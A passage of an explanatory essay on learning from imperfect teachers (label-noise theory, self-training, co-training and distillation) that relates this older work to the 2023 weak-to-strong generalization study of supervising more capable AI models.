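# Noisy labels, self-training and distillation: what earlier machine learning knew about students that outperform their teachers

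## Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that already have an answer, called a label. The labels come from a person, a rule, an instrument or another model, and some of them will be wrong. For decades researchers mostly studied how much harm the wrong labels do, but they also found, more surprisingly, that a model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than their source. The source is usually called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student, even when the teacher is only a list of rules.

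Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied imperfect teachers for a new reason, to find out whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used small language models in place of people to label training data for large ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they report that the large models nearly always did better than the small ones that had labelled their data. How surprising this is depends on what researchers already knew about students trained by imperfect teachers.

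Suppose a website wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A thousand of them contain the word "tedious", and all thousand are negative, but an annotator marks 200 of these as positive, at random. The annotator is therefore right on 80 per cent of these reviews. A very simple student that can assign only one label to each word is trained on the annotator's labels. Since "tedious" has 800 negative labels and 200 positive ones, the student learns the negative label and classifies all thousand reviews correctly.

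The student outperforms the annotator here because it is too simple to reproduce the mistakes and because the mistakes have no pattern. A student with more capacity could memorise the 200 wrong labels one by one. If the annotator had mislabelled exactly the reviews that contain "gloriously tedious", even a fairly simple student could learn the error as a rule.

It matters what the errors, or label noise, depend on. An annotator who is equally likely to mislabel any review produces random noise. A badly placed button that causes annotators to mark negative reviews as positive more often than the reverse produces class-conditional noise, since the chance of an error depends on the true class. An annotator who misses sarcasm produces instance-dependent noise, since the chance of an error depends on what the particular review says.

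Burns and colleagues classify a weak model's errors as instance-dependent noise, which they consider much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, doubt that even this description fits. A model or rule that misreads a sarcastic review will misread it every time, so the chance of an error on any given review is either zero or one, and no random process corrupts the labels. This makes it hard to carry over theorems about noise, many of which rely on randomness.

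### Where imperfect labels come from

Unlabeled reviews cost almost nothing, but people have to be paid to label them. Suppose the website has paid for 200 labels. In self-training, a model learns from those 200 reviews and then predicts labels for the remaining 99,800. It trains again on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true, usually keeping only those it gives a high probability. The teacher and the student are the same model at successive stages of training.

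The idea goes back at least to the 1960s. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern occurring at random times. With a teacher, the machine converges to the matched filter, the optimal detector for that pattern. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and derived its long-run error rate. The untaught machine does not converge to the matched filter, but Scudder concluded that it performs almost as well in any practical case. This is a weaker claim than that a student can outperform its teacher.

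Thirty years later, self-training came close to making hand labels unnecessary on a real language task. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) trained a classifier to tell whether "plant" in a sentence means a living thing or a factory. Of 7,538 occurrences of the word, he labelled the 82 near the seed word "life" as living plants and the 106 near the seed word "manufacturing" as factories, which left 7,350 unlabelled. The classifier trained on these 188 examples found further cues, such as "animal" and "employee", and used them to label any other occurrences it could classify above a probability threshold. Yarowsky then repeated the process with the new labels included. By the end, "plant growth" and "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the classifier's list of cues.

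Over twelve ambiguous words, starting from just two seed words each gave an average accuracy of 90.6 per cent, against 96.1 per cent for the same classifier trained on hand labels. Better seeds closed most of that gap. When a person quickly went through a list of words that often occur near the ambiguous one and marked which sense each pointed to, the average rose to 95.5 per cent. A version that took its seeds from dictionary definitions, and also exploited the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document, reached 96.5 per cent, slightly above the supervised figure. (The supervised classifier had no access to that document-level information, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.)

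Yarowsky's algorithm withdrew an early label if later examples lowered its probability, which removed most early mistakes. But he noticed that some strong cues could become entrenched as indicators of the wrong sense, so he periodically widened the window of surrounding words and randomly shifted the threshold. The same problem could arise with film reviews. A model that starts with "dark" as a negative cue will label admiring reviews of thrillers as negative, and those labels will strengthen the cue in the next round.

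Co-training tries to get around this by using two learners with different information. On the film site, one model might read only the reviews, and the other only the readers' comments on them. Each model labels the cases it is most confident about, and those labels go into a common training set. If the first model can't classify a sarcastic review correctly, the second may be able to do so easily from the comments, and the first can then learn from that label.

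Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced co-training for classifying web pages. One learner used the words on a page and the other used the words in links pointing to it. They assume that either of these views would be enough to classify the page, given sufficient labelled data, and that the two are not too closely correlated, since a second view that only repeats the first adds no information.

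They tested it on picking out course home pages from 1,051 pages collected from four university computer science departments. The learners began with 12 labelled pages, three positive and nine negative. In each of 30 rounds, each learner added the one page it most confidently classified as positive and the three it most confidently classified as negative. This added at most 240 machine-made labels. The results below are averages over five random splits of the data.

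| Test error (per cent) | 12 labelled pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Words in the links | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Both combined | 11.1 | 5.0 |

The combined error fell by more than half without any additional human labels, but the link-based learner hardly improved. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express the target well. They also caution that results from one data set with one target category do not establish how co-training behaves in general.

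Distillation was developed for a different problem, in which the teacher was good but took too much computation to run. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 trained a single decision tree (a classifier built as a sequence of simple questions) to match the predictions of a whole collection of trees. In 2006, Bucilua and colleagues similarly compressed an ensemble of neural networks into one network. Most people now use "distillation" to mean the version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015).

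Their student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than from its verdicts. A verdict of "positive" is the same for a rave and for a lukewarm notice, but a teacher might give the rave a probability of 0.98 and the lukewarm notice 0.60, and the difference is information. To make more of it available, Hinton and colleagues soften the probabilities with a number T, the temperature. If the network produces a raw score z for each class, the probability of class i is

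q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With scores of 4 for positive and 0 for negative, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, while a temperature of 4 gives 0.73 and 0.27. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. When true labels are available, a second term in the training objective rewards the student for predicting them too. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving this term considerably less weight than the one for matching the teacher's probabilities.

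On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained only on the true labels, without regularization, made 146, but it made 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, the student's training images included no 3s, so it could learn about them only from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits. After an adjustment to its bias for that class, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. The adjustment was chosen to suit the test set, so the exact figure overstates how well the method works, but it is remarkable that the student recognised 3s at all.

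In these experiments the student performed almost as well as the teacher, which was good enough because the aim was a smaller model. Furlanello and colleagues instead gave the student the same architecture as the teacher and reported that the student outperformed the teacher. Distillation between identical architectures is now known as self-distillation.

In programmatic weak supervision, the teacher can be a set of hand-written rules instead of a trained model. These rules, called labelling functions, vote for a label on some examples and abstain on the rest. A program combines the votes, and a classifier called the end model trains on the result. In Lang and colleagues' sentiment example, the rules label a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and abstain otherwise.

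Some students learn only to copy these two rules. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then fits its training labels perfectly but is useless on texts that contain neither word. But when Lang and colleagues used the same labels to train a simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns sentences into vectors, it was more accurate than the rules on the texts they covered, and it did reasonably well on the others. The SentenceBERT student did better because its representation of the text made it harder to fit the rules and nothing else.

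### The 2023 experiment

Developers steer chatbots largely through human ratings, which work as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. A system much more capable than its raters might write a million lines of code that none of them could check. Burns and colleagues wanted a version of this problem they could study immediately, so they replaced the human with a small model and the superhuman system with a large one. Both were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a large body of text. Finetuning continues that training on a particular task.

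To apply this design to film reviews, the experimenters first finetune the small model on true labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. It then labels a held-out set of reviews, because it could simply reproduce the true labels for the reviews it was trained on. Its predictions, including the mistakes, are the weak labels. The experimenters finetune the large model on these to get the strong student. Finally, they separately finetune the large model on true labels to measure how well it performs with proper supervision, and call that performance the strong ceiling.

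Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor classifies 72 per cent of reviews correctly, the strong student 81 per cent and the strong ceiling 92 per cent, the PGR is 9/20, or 0.45. A student that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0, one that matches it scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Since PGR is a ratio, it can make small differences look large. With accuracies of 90, 91 and 92 per cent, the PGR is 0.5, although the student beats its supervisor by only one percentage point.

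Hinton and colleagues had reported a similar fraction eight years earlier. For a speech recogniser, averaging ten models raised the share of correctly classified audio frames from 58.9 to 61.1 per cent, and a single distilled model reached 60.8, keeping more than 80 per cent of the gain. The teacher's accuracy is the upper end of their scale but the lower end of the one used in PGR.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and found positive PGR in almost every combination of supervisor, student and task. This held even with naive finetuning, which means training on the weak labels with no special precautions. The student's training rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor, so with unlimited data a sufficiently capable student would reproduce the supervisor exactly, errors included, and PGR would be zero. The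 students in these experiments were trained on limited data for a small number of passes.

The size of the effect varied widely. On 22 language datasets, all converted to binary classification, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, although the median was nearer a quarter with the smallest supervisor. Larger students recovered more. On chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best move, the student could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when it was close in size to its supervisor, but recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student grew.

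The weakest results came from reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. This is a concern because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers use to steer chatbots. Burns and colleagues inferred that training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems without further techniques. They tried several, including an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions.

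They were well aware of the older student-teacher literature. They single out Furlanello and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Xie and colleagues as work in which the student was already at least as capable as its teacher, and name two differences. The earlier students started from random weights, and they had access to true labels. (They add that their own supervisors were also much further below their students than was usual.)

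True labels made learning easier for the earlier students, because part of their training objective pushed them towards the right answer wherever the teacher was wrong. But they also started from random weights, which made learning harder, since a student that starts from nothing has to learn what a positive review is from the training data. A pretrained student may already be able to recognise one, in which case the weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities the task requires. This is how Burns and colleagues explain why a student might outperform a weaker teacher.

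However, neither difference separates the 2023 study from all of the earlier work. Yarowsky trained his classifier without hand-labelled sentences, using only labels derived from seed words. According to Lang and colleagues, programmatic weak supervision typically finetunes a pretrained network on labels produced by hand-written rules, which can be wrong.

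## Proofs about wrong labels: when errors cancel and when they do not

The oldest theorems about wrong labels concern a teacher that makes mistakes at random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The official sometimes misses contraband, or blames an innocent person after someone else has hidden contraband in their bag. In their model, each search independently gives the wrong verdict with the same probability η, which is below one half.

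Take any rule the official might adopt, and let d be the share of travellers it misclassifies. The rule disagrees with a recorded verdict in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the verdict is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the verdict is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Adding the two gives

disagreement with the labels = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

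Since η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so disagreement rises with d. The correct rule, for which d is zero, therefore fits the noisy labels best. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40 per cent of all the labels, while a rule with a true error of 10 per cent disagrees with 42 per cent. A student that picks the better-fitting rule makes no mistakes, although its teacher is right only 60 per cent of the time. The film reviews containing "tedious" were a small example of this.

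When η is exactly one half, every rule is expected to disagree with half the labels, so the labels carry no information. Just below one half, they carry so little that the student needs a lot of them. The expected disagreement of a rule with true error ε differs from that of the correct rule by only ε(1 − 2η). The sample the student needs to detect this difference grows with the inverse square of the difference, so noise multiplies the sample size by 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 25 when 40 per cent of labels are wrong, 100 at 45 per cent and 2,500 at 49 per cent.

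Suppose a student chooses among a thousand candidate rules, and we want to be 95 per cent sure that the chosen rule's true error is no higher than 10 per cent. About 100 clean labels are enough. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, Angluin and Laird's proof requires about 53,000. Some of that increase comes from the method of proof, and Laird had already found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the maximum true error allowed.

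The student can estimate η from the labels. The correct rule disagrees with them at a rate of exactly η, and every other rule disagrees more often, so the lowest disagreement rate is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guessed upper bound of 1/4 on η and checks whether some rule's disagreement rate is clearly below that bound. If none is, it raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample each time.

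However, finding the best-fitting rule can take an impractical amount of computation. Angluin and Laird prove that the search is NP-complete even for rules that only require certain yes-or-no attributes to all be present, though they give a fast method for one important family of logical formulas that works by testing each part of the formula separately. So the theorem shows that the noisy labels contain enough information to identify the correct rule, but not that a given training method will find it.

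### Losses that tolerate random noise

Neural networks are trained to lower a loss, which measures how badly their predicted probabilities fit the labels, rather than to minimize a count of disagreements. With the wrong loss, the label errors may no longer cancel. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which even mild random noise leaves a linear model close to guessing, so label noise can harm even a simple student.

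Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a condition on the loss that restores the cancellation. Take a prediction, work out its loss under each of the k possible labels, and add these up. If the total is the same constant C for every prediction, the loss is symmetric. Now suppose that noise replaces each label, with probability η, by one of the other k − 1 labels at random. The average loss then becomes

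loss on noisy labels = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × loss on true labels

With two classes and C = 1, this reduces to Angluin and Laird's identity. Any classifier that minimises the right-hand loss also minimises the left-hand one, as long as η is below (k − 1)/k. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Mean absolute error meets the condition. If the network gives probability u to the labelled class, this loss is 2 − 2u. For a review that the network considers positive with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.2 if the label is positive and 1.8 if it is negative, and the two add up to 2 at any probability. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is log(1/u) and does not meet the condition. For the same review, the two losses are 0.11 and 2.30, a total of 2.41, but at a probability of 0.99 they are 0.01 and 4.61, a total of 4.62. A wrong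 label on a review that the network classifies confidently therefore has a large effect on training, and the network can reduce the loss by memorising that label or becoming less confident.

Cross-entropy can still produce a correct classifier. With unlimited data and 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random, a network flexible enough to fit any probabilities would learn to give positive reviews a 0.6 probability of a positive label. That is above one half, so it would still classify them as positive. The choice of loss matters when the student cannot represent those probabilities or has too little data to estimate them.

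Ghosh and colleagues tested the two losses on film reviews from the site IMDb, training on 20,000 of them with randomly flipped labels.

| Test accuracy (per cent) | No labels flipped | 15 per cent flipped | 30 per cent flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 88.1 | 85.0 | 73.5 |

Mean absolute error was clearly better, but it still lost almost 15 points, which we would not expect from the theorem alone. The theorem describes the exact minimiser of the expected loss, but a network trained by gradient descent on a finite sample need not be close to that minimiser. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that training with mean absolute error is slow, because the gradient can quickly become very small.

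Later work sought losses that keep this tolerance of wrong labels but let models learn faster. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes combined losses of this kind, including generalized cross-entropy, which interpolates between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Convex losses are easier to minimise, but according to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), only one non-trivial convex loss satisfies the symmetry condition while also treating all classes alike and never rising as a prediction improves.

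### Errors that favour one class

Suppose the badly placed button on the review site causes annotators to mark 40 per cent of negative reviews as positive, and never the reverse. Some reviews are ambiguous, so let p be the probability that a review of a given kind is truly positive. The share of such reviews with a positive label is then 0.4 + 0.6p. A student that fits the labels will predict "positive" whenever this share exceeds one half, which happens when p is above 1/6. For example, if only a fifth of lukewarm reviews are truly positive, 52 per cent of them get positive labels, and the student classifies them all as positive.

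The student still gets the clear cases right, because reviews that are certainly negative are labelled positive only 40 per cent of the time, and reviews that are certainly positive are always labelled positive. The noise harms accuracy only on ambiguous reviews, where it shifts the threshold at which the best-fitting student switches from negative to positive.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculated the shift for any pair of flip rates and proposed two ways to undo it. One is to move the threshold back. In the example, p is one half when 70 per cent of the labels are positive, so the student should answer "positive" only above 70 per cent. Training can achieve this by giving a weight of 0.7 to answering "positive" against a negative label and 0.3 to the opposite mistake. The first weight is larger because negative labels on this site are always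 true.

The other repair rewrites the loss. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a positive review gets a negative label, ρ₋ the chance that a negative review gets a positive label, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ the ordinary losses of a prediction under the two labels. The corrected losses are

for a positive label: [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

for a negative label: [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

In the example, a positive label keeps its ordinary loss ℓ₊, and a negative label has the loss (ℓ₋ − 0.4ℓ₊)/0.6. A truly negative review has a negative label 60 per cent of the time and a positive one 40 per cent of the time, so its average corrected loss is (ℓ₋ − 0.4ℓ₊) + 0.4ℓ₊ = ℓ₋. The effects of the wrong labels therefore cancel on average, whatever the student predicts. The denominator is one minus the sum of the two flip rates, so as that sum approaches one, the corrected losses become very large and the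 student needs more data to average them out.

Natarajan and colleagues report 88.5 per cent accuracy on an artificial two-dimensional data set with 40 per cent of the labels flipped in each class, against 90.8 per cent with none flipped. This small drop is evidence for Angluin and Laird's identity more than for the correction, because with equal flip rates the weighted method is the same as ordinary training. On a heart-disease data set with fewer than 300 patients, the corrected loss gave 83.0 per cent accuracy with 20 per cent of labels flipped, but only 57.0 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. Such a large drop is to be expected when the noise is high and the sample is small.

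Patrini and colleagues extended the correction to many classes with a transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that an example of class i gets label j. Their backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. Their forward correction instead multiplies the student's predicted probabilities by the transpose of T before comparing them with the label. For the lukewarm reviews, this turns a correct prediction of 0.2 into 0.52, which matches the labels, so training leaves the prediction at 0.2. Forward correction did better in their experiments, partly because it avoids inverting a matrix.

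Both corrections need T, which is usually unknown. Patrini and colleagues prove that the noisy labels are enough to recover T if every class has a "perfect example", an input that belongs to the class with certainty. If an unmistakably negative review is labelled positive 40 per cent of the time, those labels must be errors. Without such examples, noise and ambiguity can look identical, however many noisy labels are collected. Reviews with 60 per cent positive labels might be a mixture of positive and negative ones labelled by a perfect annotator, or they might all be positive and labelled by an annotator who is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

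### Errors that depend on the example

When some examples are harder to label than others, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be wrong, even if fewer than half of all labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird give a case with only two items, a and b, that are both positive. Item a makes up 10 per cent of the data and is mislabelled 60 per cent of the time. Item b makes up the other 90 per cent and is mislabelled 48 per cent of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the labels, but the rule that a is negative and b is positive disagrees with only 47.2 per cent.

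The correct rule loses here because most of the labels on item a are wrong. It would win again if every item had a noise rate below one half. Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this for symmetric losses, provided that some classifier available to the student has a true loss of zero. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly. If the best available classifier has a loss of 0.05 and the noise rate reaches 0.4 on some reviews, a student trained on the noisy labels could have a loss as high as 0.25.

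Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the damage from wrong labels separately for each input. With two classes, let p be the probability that an input is truly positive and q the probability that its label is positive. The relative signal strength is (q − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if that is negative. For example, a review that is certainly positive (p = 1) but is labelled positive only 60 per cent of the time (q = 0.6) has a strength of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The strength is zero wherever the more likely label differs from the more likely true class.

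They then prove a limit on every learning method. If the signal is too weak on 10 per cent of the inputs, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an error less than five percentage points above the best achievable. More data will not help, since it only shows more exactly how the noisy labels are distributed. For example, negative reviews with 30 per cent noise and positive reviews with 70 per cent noise would both have 70 per cent negative labels.

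More surprisingly, a student can ignore the noise and do nearly as well as possible. If it fits the labels as though they were true, its excess error is at most ten points, plus an amount that shrinks as the data grow. The gap between five and ten exists because a learner that knew which inputs were misleading could guess at random on them and be right half the time. Methods that correct for noise can still help, but only if they make a further assumption about the errors.

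Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence on how often real annotators mislead a student in this way. They used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes labelled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, but they estimated that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels on at most about 4 per cent of images. A linear classifier trained on those noisy labels without correction reached 95.7 per cent accuracy, using features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The 4 per cent figure is a conjecture based on comparing two trained classifiers, but it suggests that most of these annotators' errors were of the kind that cancels.

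An adversary would choose errors that do not cancel. In Valiant's 1985 malicious model, an adversary controls each example with probability η and may invent both the example and its label. Angluin and Laird report a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no algorithm can reach an error of ε when η is ε or more. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives the limit more exactly as ε/(1 + ε) for a learner that must choose one fixed rule. Such a learner can reach 10 per cent error only if the adversary controls less than about 9 per cent of the examples, whereas 40 per cent random noise would not prevent it from doing so.

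A forgery argument gives the same figure. Suppose the learner is unsure about only one item, which makes up a share ε of the clean data. Honest examples of this item, with its true label, appear at a rate of (1 − η)ε. If the adversary uses all its examples on the same item with the opposite label, those appear at a rate of η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), these rates are equal and the learner sees both labels equally often. A fixed rule has to choose one label and may be wrong on the whole share ε, but a randomized rule can guess between them, so it can tolerate slightly more malicious noise.

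### A teacher that makes the same mistake every time

A weak model's errors follow patterns, though they are not chosen to mislead the student. Suppose two teachers each label 80 per cent of reviews correctly. The first is right on every review of up to a thousand words and wrong on every longer one, and one review in five is longer. The second makes its errors at random. The table shows how often two possible students disagree with each teacher's labels.

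| What the student learns | True error (per cent) | Disagreement if errors are random | Disagreement if errors fall on every long review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The correct rule for short reviews, its reverse for long ones | 20 | 32 | 0 |

The correct rule fits the labels better when the errors are random, but when the errors are fixed, the best fit is an exact copy of the teacher. Giving a flexible student more of the same teacher's labels then only makes it copy the teacher more reliably.

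With two classes, every disagreement between student and teacher is either a correction or a new mistake. The student's error is therefore the teacher's error, minus the corrections, plus the new mistakes. The student outperforms the teacher only if it makes more corrections than new mistakes, but the training objective penalizes both equally. Fitting the teacher's labels perfectly would remove the corrections, so something has to prevent that, such as the student's limited capacity, a small number of training steps, or what it learned before it saw the labels.

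Because errors like these involve no randomness, Lang and colleagues reject class-conditional noise and the other common models as descriptions of them. They also show how little an existing bound for programmatic weak supervision, by Fu and colleagues, can explain. In their example with the keywords "incredible" and "horrible", suppose the rules are wrong on a share α of the texts they cover. The bound on the student's error there is 4α(1 − α). If the rules are wrong 20 per cent of the time, the bound is 64 per cent, so it cannot account for a student that improves on them. (Their own bounds, which rest on a different assumption, come later.)

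The objection seems right, although it is partly about whether to call these errors noise. Zhu and colleagues define instance-dependent noise in a way that allows a noise rate of zero on short reviews and one on long ones, and their theorems still hold. But the signal strength is zero on exactly the reviews that the teacher gets wrong. For a student that ignores the noise, the theorems then guarantee only an error of at most 20 per cent plus a term that shrinks with more data. That bound is no better than the teacher's error, so the theorems give no reason to expect the student to improve on the teacher.

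The errors can still cancel if the student sees which words a review contains but has no information about its length, and long reviews otherwise resemble short ones. Among reviews that look alike to this student, the teacher is wrong one time in five, just as if it erred at random. The student cannot represent the rule "reverse the verdict on long reviews", so the correct rule fits the teacher's labels better than any other rule it can represent. This works only if the teacher is right about most reviews that look alike to the student. If 60 per cent of the reviews were long, the same student would learn to reverse every verdict. A large pretrained language model can probably tell a long review from a short one, so it would not have this protection.

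## Proofs about co-training and self-training

The student that had no information about a review's length could outperform its teacher because it could not reproduce errors that depended on length. Co-training tries to protect the student from the teacher's errors in the same way, by giving it different features from the teacher's. Blum and Mitchell proved that if the two sets of features are independent given the true label, even a very inaccurate teacher can be used to train an accurate student.

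The film site has one model for reviews and another for readers' comments. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and a crude keyword rule labels 70 per cent of the reviews in each class correctly. The rule labels every review, and the comments model trains on those labels using only the comments.

The theorem requires the two views to be conditionally independent given the true label, which is a stronger condition than low correlation. Among positive reviews, then, the wording of a review has no bearing on the comments it attracts, and the same holds among negative reviews. The positive reviews that the rule gets wrong therefore attract the same mix of comments as those it gets right. The rule's errors may follow a strict pattern in the words of the reviews, but they act as random noise at a rate of 30 per cent for the comments model.

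The random-noise identity therefore implies that the correct rule for comments fits these labels best. This much noise multiplies the required sample by about six, but unlabelled reviews cost almost nothing. With enough reviews, the comments model can become as accurate as we like, and it can then label data for a new model that reads the reviews.

The first predictor need not be right most of the time in both classes. Let p be the share of examples that are truly positive, c the share that the predictor calls positive, and q the share of those calls that are correct. The two noise rates are

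chance that a positive example gets a negative label = 1 − qc/p

chance that a negative example gets a positive label = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

and their sum is 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)). This is below one whenever q exceeds p, so the predictor's positive calls only have to be right more often than random calls would be. Blum and Mitchell prove that any class of rules that is learnable under random noise is also learnable under these two rates, as long as their sum is below one.

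For example, take 1,000 web pages, of which 200 are course home pages. The word "handouts" appears on 100 pages, and 50 of those are course pages. A predictor that uses only this word mislabels 75 per cent of the course pages and about 6 per cent of the others. If we change 41 per cent of the predictor's negative labels to positive at random, the noise rate becomes 44 per cent in both classes. That is below one half, so the errors still cancel, but the student needs about 81 times as many examples as it would with clean labels.

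However, Blum and Mitchell doubted that conditional independence was very plausible, because it would let unlabelled data alone almost determine the classes. Under this assumption, there are only four ways to label the data so that the two views always agree: the correct labelling, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative. The weak predictor would only be needed to indicate which class is positive. On the film site, sarcastic reviews probably attract sarcastic comments, which would make the two views dependent even within a class.

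Their web-page experiment is a weak test of the theorem, because the theorem requires only one pass, in which the first predictor labels everything, whereas the learners in the experiment added labels gradually. The final error of 5 per cent is still good, since always answering "not a course page" would give 22 per cent.

### Expansion instead of independence

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition, called expansion, that also explains why repeated rounds help. Each learner either confidently labels an example positive or abstains. Expansion requires that, among the positive examples, the share on which exactly one learner is confident be at least ε times the share on which both are or the share on which neither is, whichever is smaller. If this condition fails badly, the learners may run out of examples on which one can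 help the other.

Suppose reviews fall into many clusters, such as admiring reviews of slow thrillers, and comments do too. Under independence, a positive review from any cluster could attract comments from any positive cluster, so labels would spread everywhere in one step. Balcan and colleagues consider a case in which each cluster of reviews is linked to only three clusters of comments. A label spreads through its review cluster, then to three comment clusters, then to the review clusters linked to those, and so on. If the links are spread out enough, labels eventually reach every positive cluster. As long as there are fewer positive examples on which both learners are confident than on which neither has an opinion, the share on which both are confident grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round.

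The proof makes the strong assumption that the learners are never confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a rough calculation, supported by simulations in which 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of the links between clusters joined a positive cluster to a negative one. The learners then become confident that some negatives are positive, and this error spreads through the negatives just as correct labels spread through the positives. In each class, the spread is fastest when it has reached about half the examples. If the classes are the same size, accuracy therefore peaks when the share of positives reached and the share of negatives wrongly reached add up to 100 per cent. For instance, once the learners have reached 90 per cent of the positives and 10 per cent of the negatives, further rounds will add mistakes faster than correct labels.

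### Self-training with deep networks

Self-training has only one learner and one set of features. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) in effect uses slightly altered copies of an example as the second view, such as a cropped photograph or a review with a word replaced by a synonym. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations can make them identical.

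Their version of expansion requires any small enough set of examples from one class to have a neighbourhood (which includes the set itself) at least c times as large as the set. They also require separation, which means that at most a small share μ of examples can be altered into examples of another class. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c must be above 3.

The student minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. One is how often it disagrees with the teacher's pseudo-labels, and the other is how often some small alteration of an example changes its answer. The second term rewards consistency between neighbours. Wei and colleagues prove that the best student under this objective satisfies

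student's error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × teacher's error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

If the teacher mislabels 10 per cent of each class, with c equal to 6 and μ equal to zero, then the student's error is at most 4 per cent.

To see why, suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 reviews, and a perfectly consistent student repeats 40 of these mistakes and corrects the other 60. By expansion, the 40 reviews have a neighbourhood of at least 240 reviews from the same class, and the teacher labelled at least 140 of those correctly. The student must give neighbours the same answer, so it is wrong on these 140 too. It therefore disagrees with at least 200 of the teacher's labels, 60 where it corrected the teacher and 140 where it made new mistakes. The correct rule disagrees with only 100, so it fits the labels better, and training would not produce this student.

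The same count rules out any student that repeats more than 20 of the teacher's mistakes. A student that repeats exactly 20 has corrected 80, so it can make at most 20 new mistakes without fitting the teacher's labels worse than the correct rule does. Its total is then at most 40 mistakes, or 4 per cent.

In this argument, the teacher's errors can be systematic rather than random, as long as they have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The teacher that misjudged every review of more than a thousand words would usually fail this test. If long reviews are a fifth of each class, their neighbourhood would have to cover more than 60 per cent of the class, but swapping a few words connects them only to reviews just under the limit. Cutting every review to its opening paragraph might connect long reviews with short ones, but it would violate separation if the verdict comes at the end.

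Expansion is hard to check on real data because it concerns every example that could occur, not just those in a training set. Wei and colleagues looked for evidence in images generated by a neural network called BigGAN. They searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, while the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. This supports the assumption for pictures but leaves it open for chess positions or chatbot answers. The theorem also describes the best student under an objective that includes a consistency term. The naive finetuning that Burns and colleagues used has no such term, so the argument covers it only if pretraining has already made the student consistent. Lang and colleagues later adapted expansion to that setting.

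### Turning a weak classifier into a strong one

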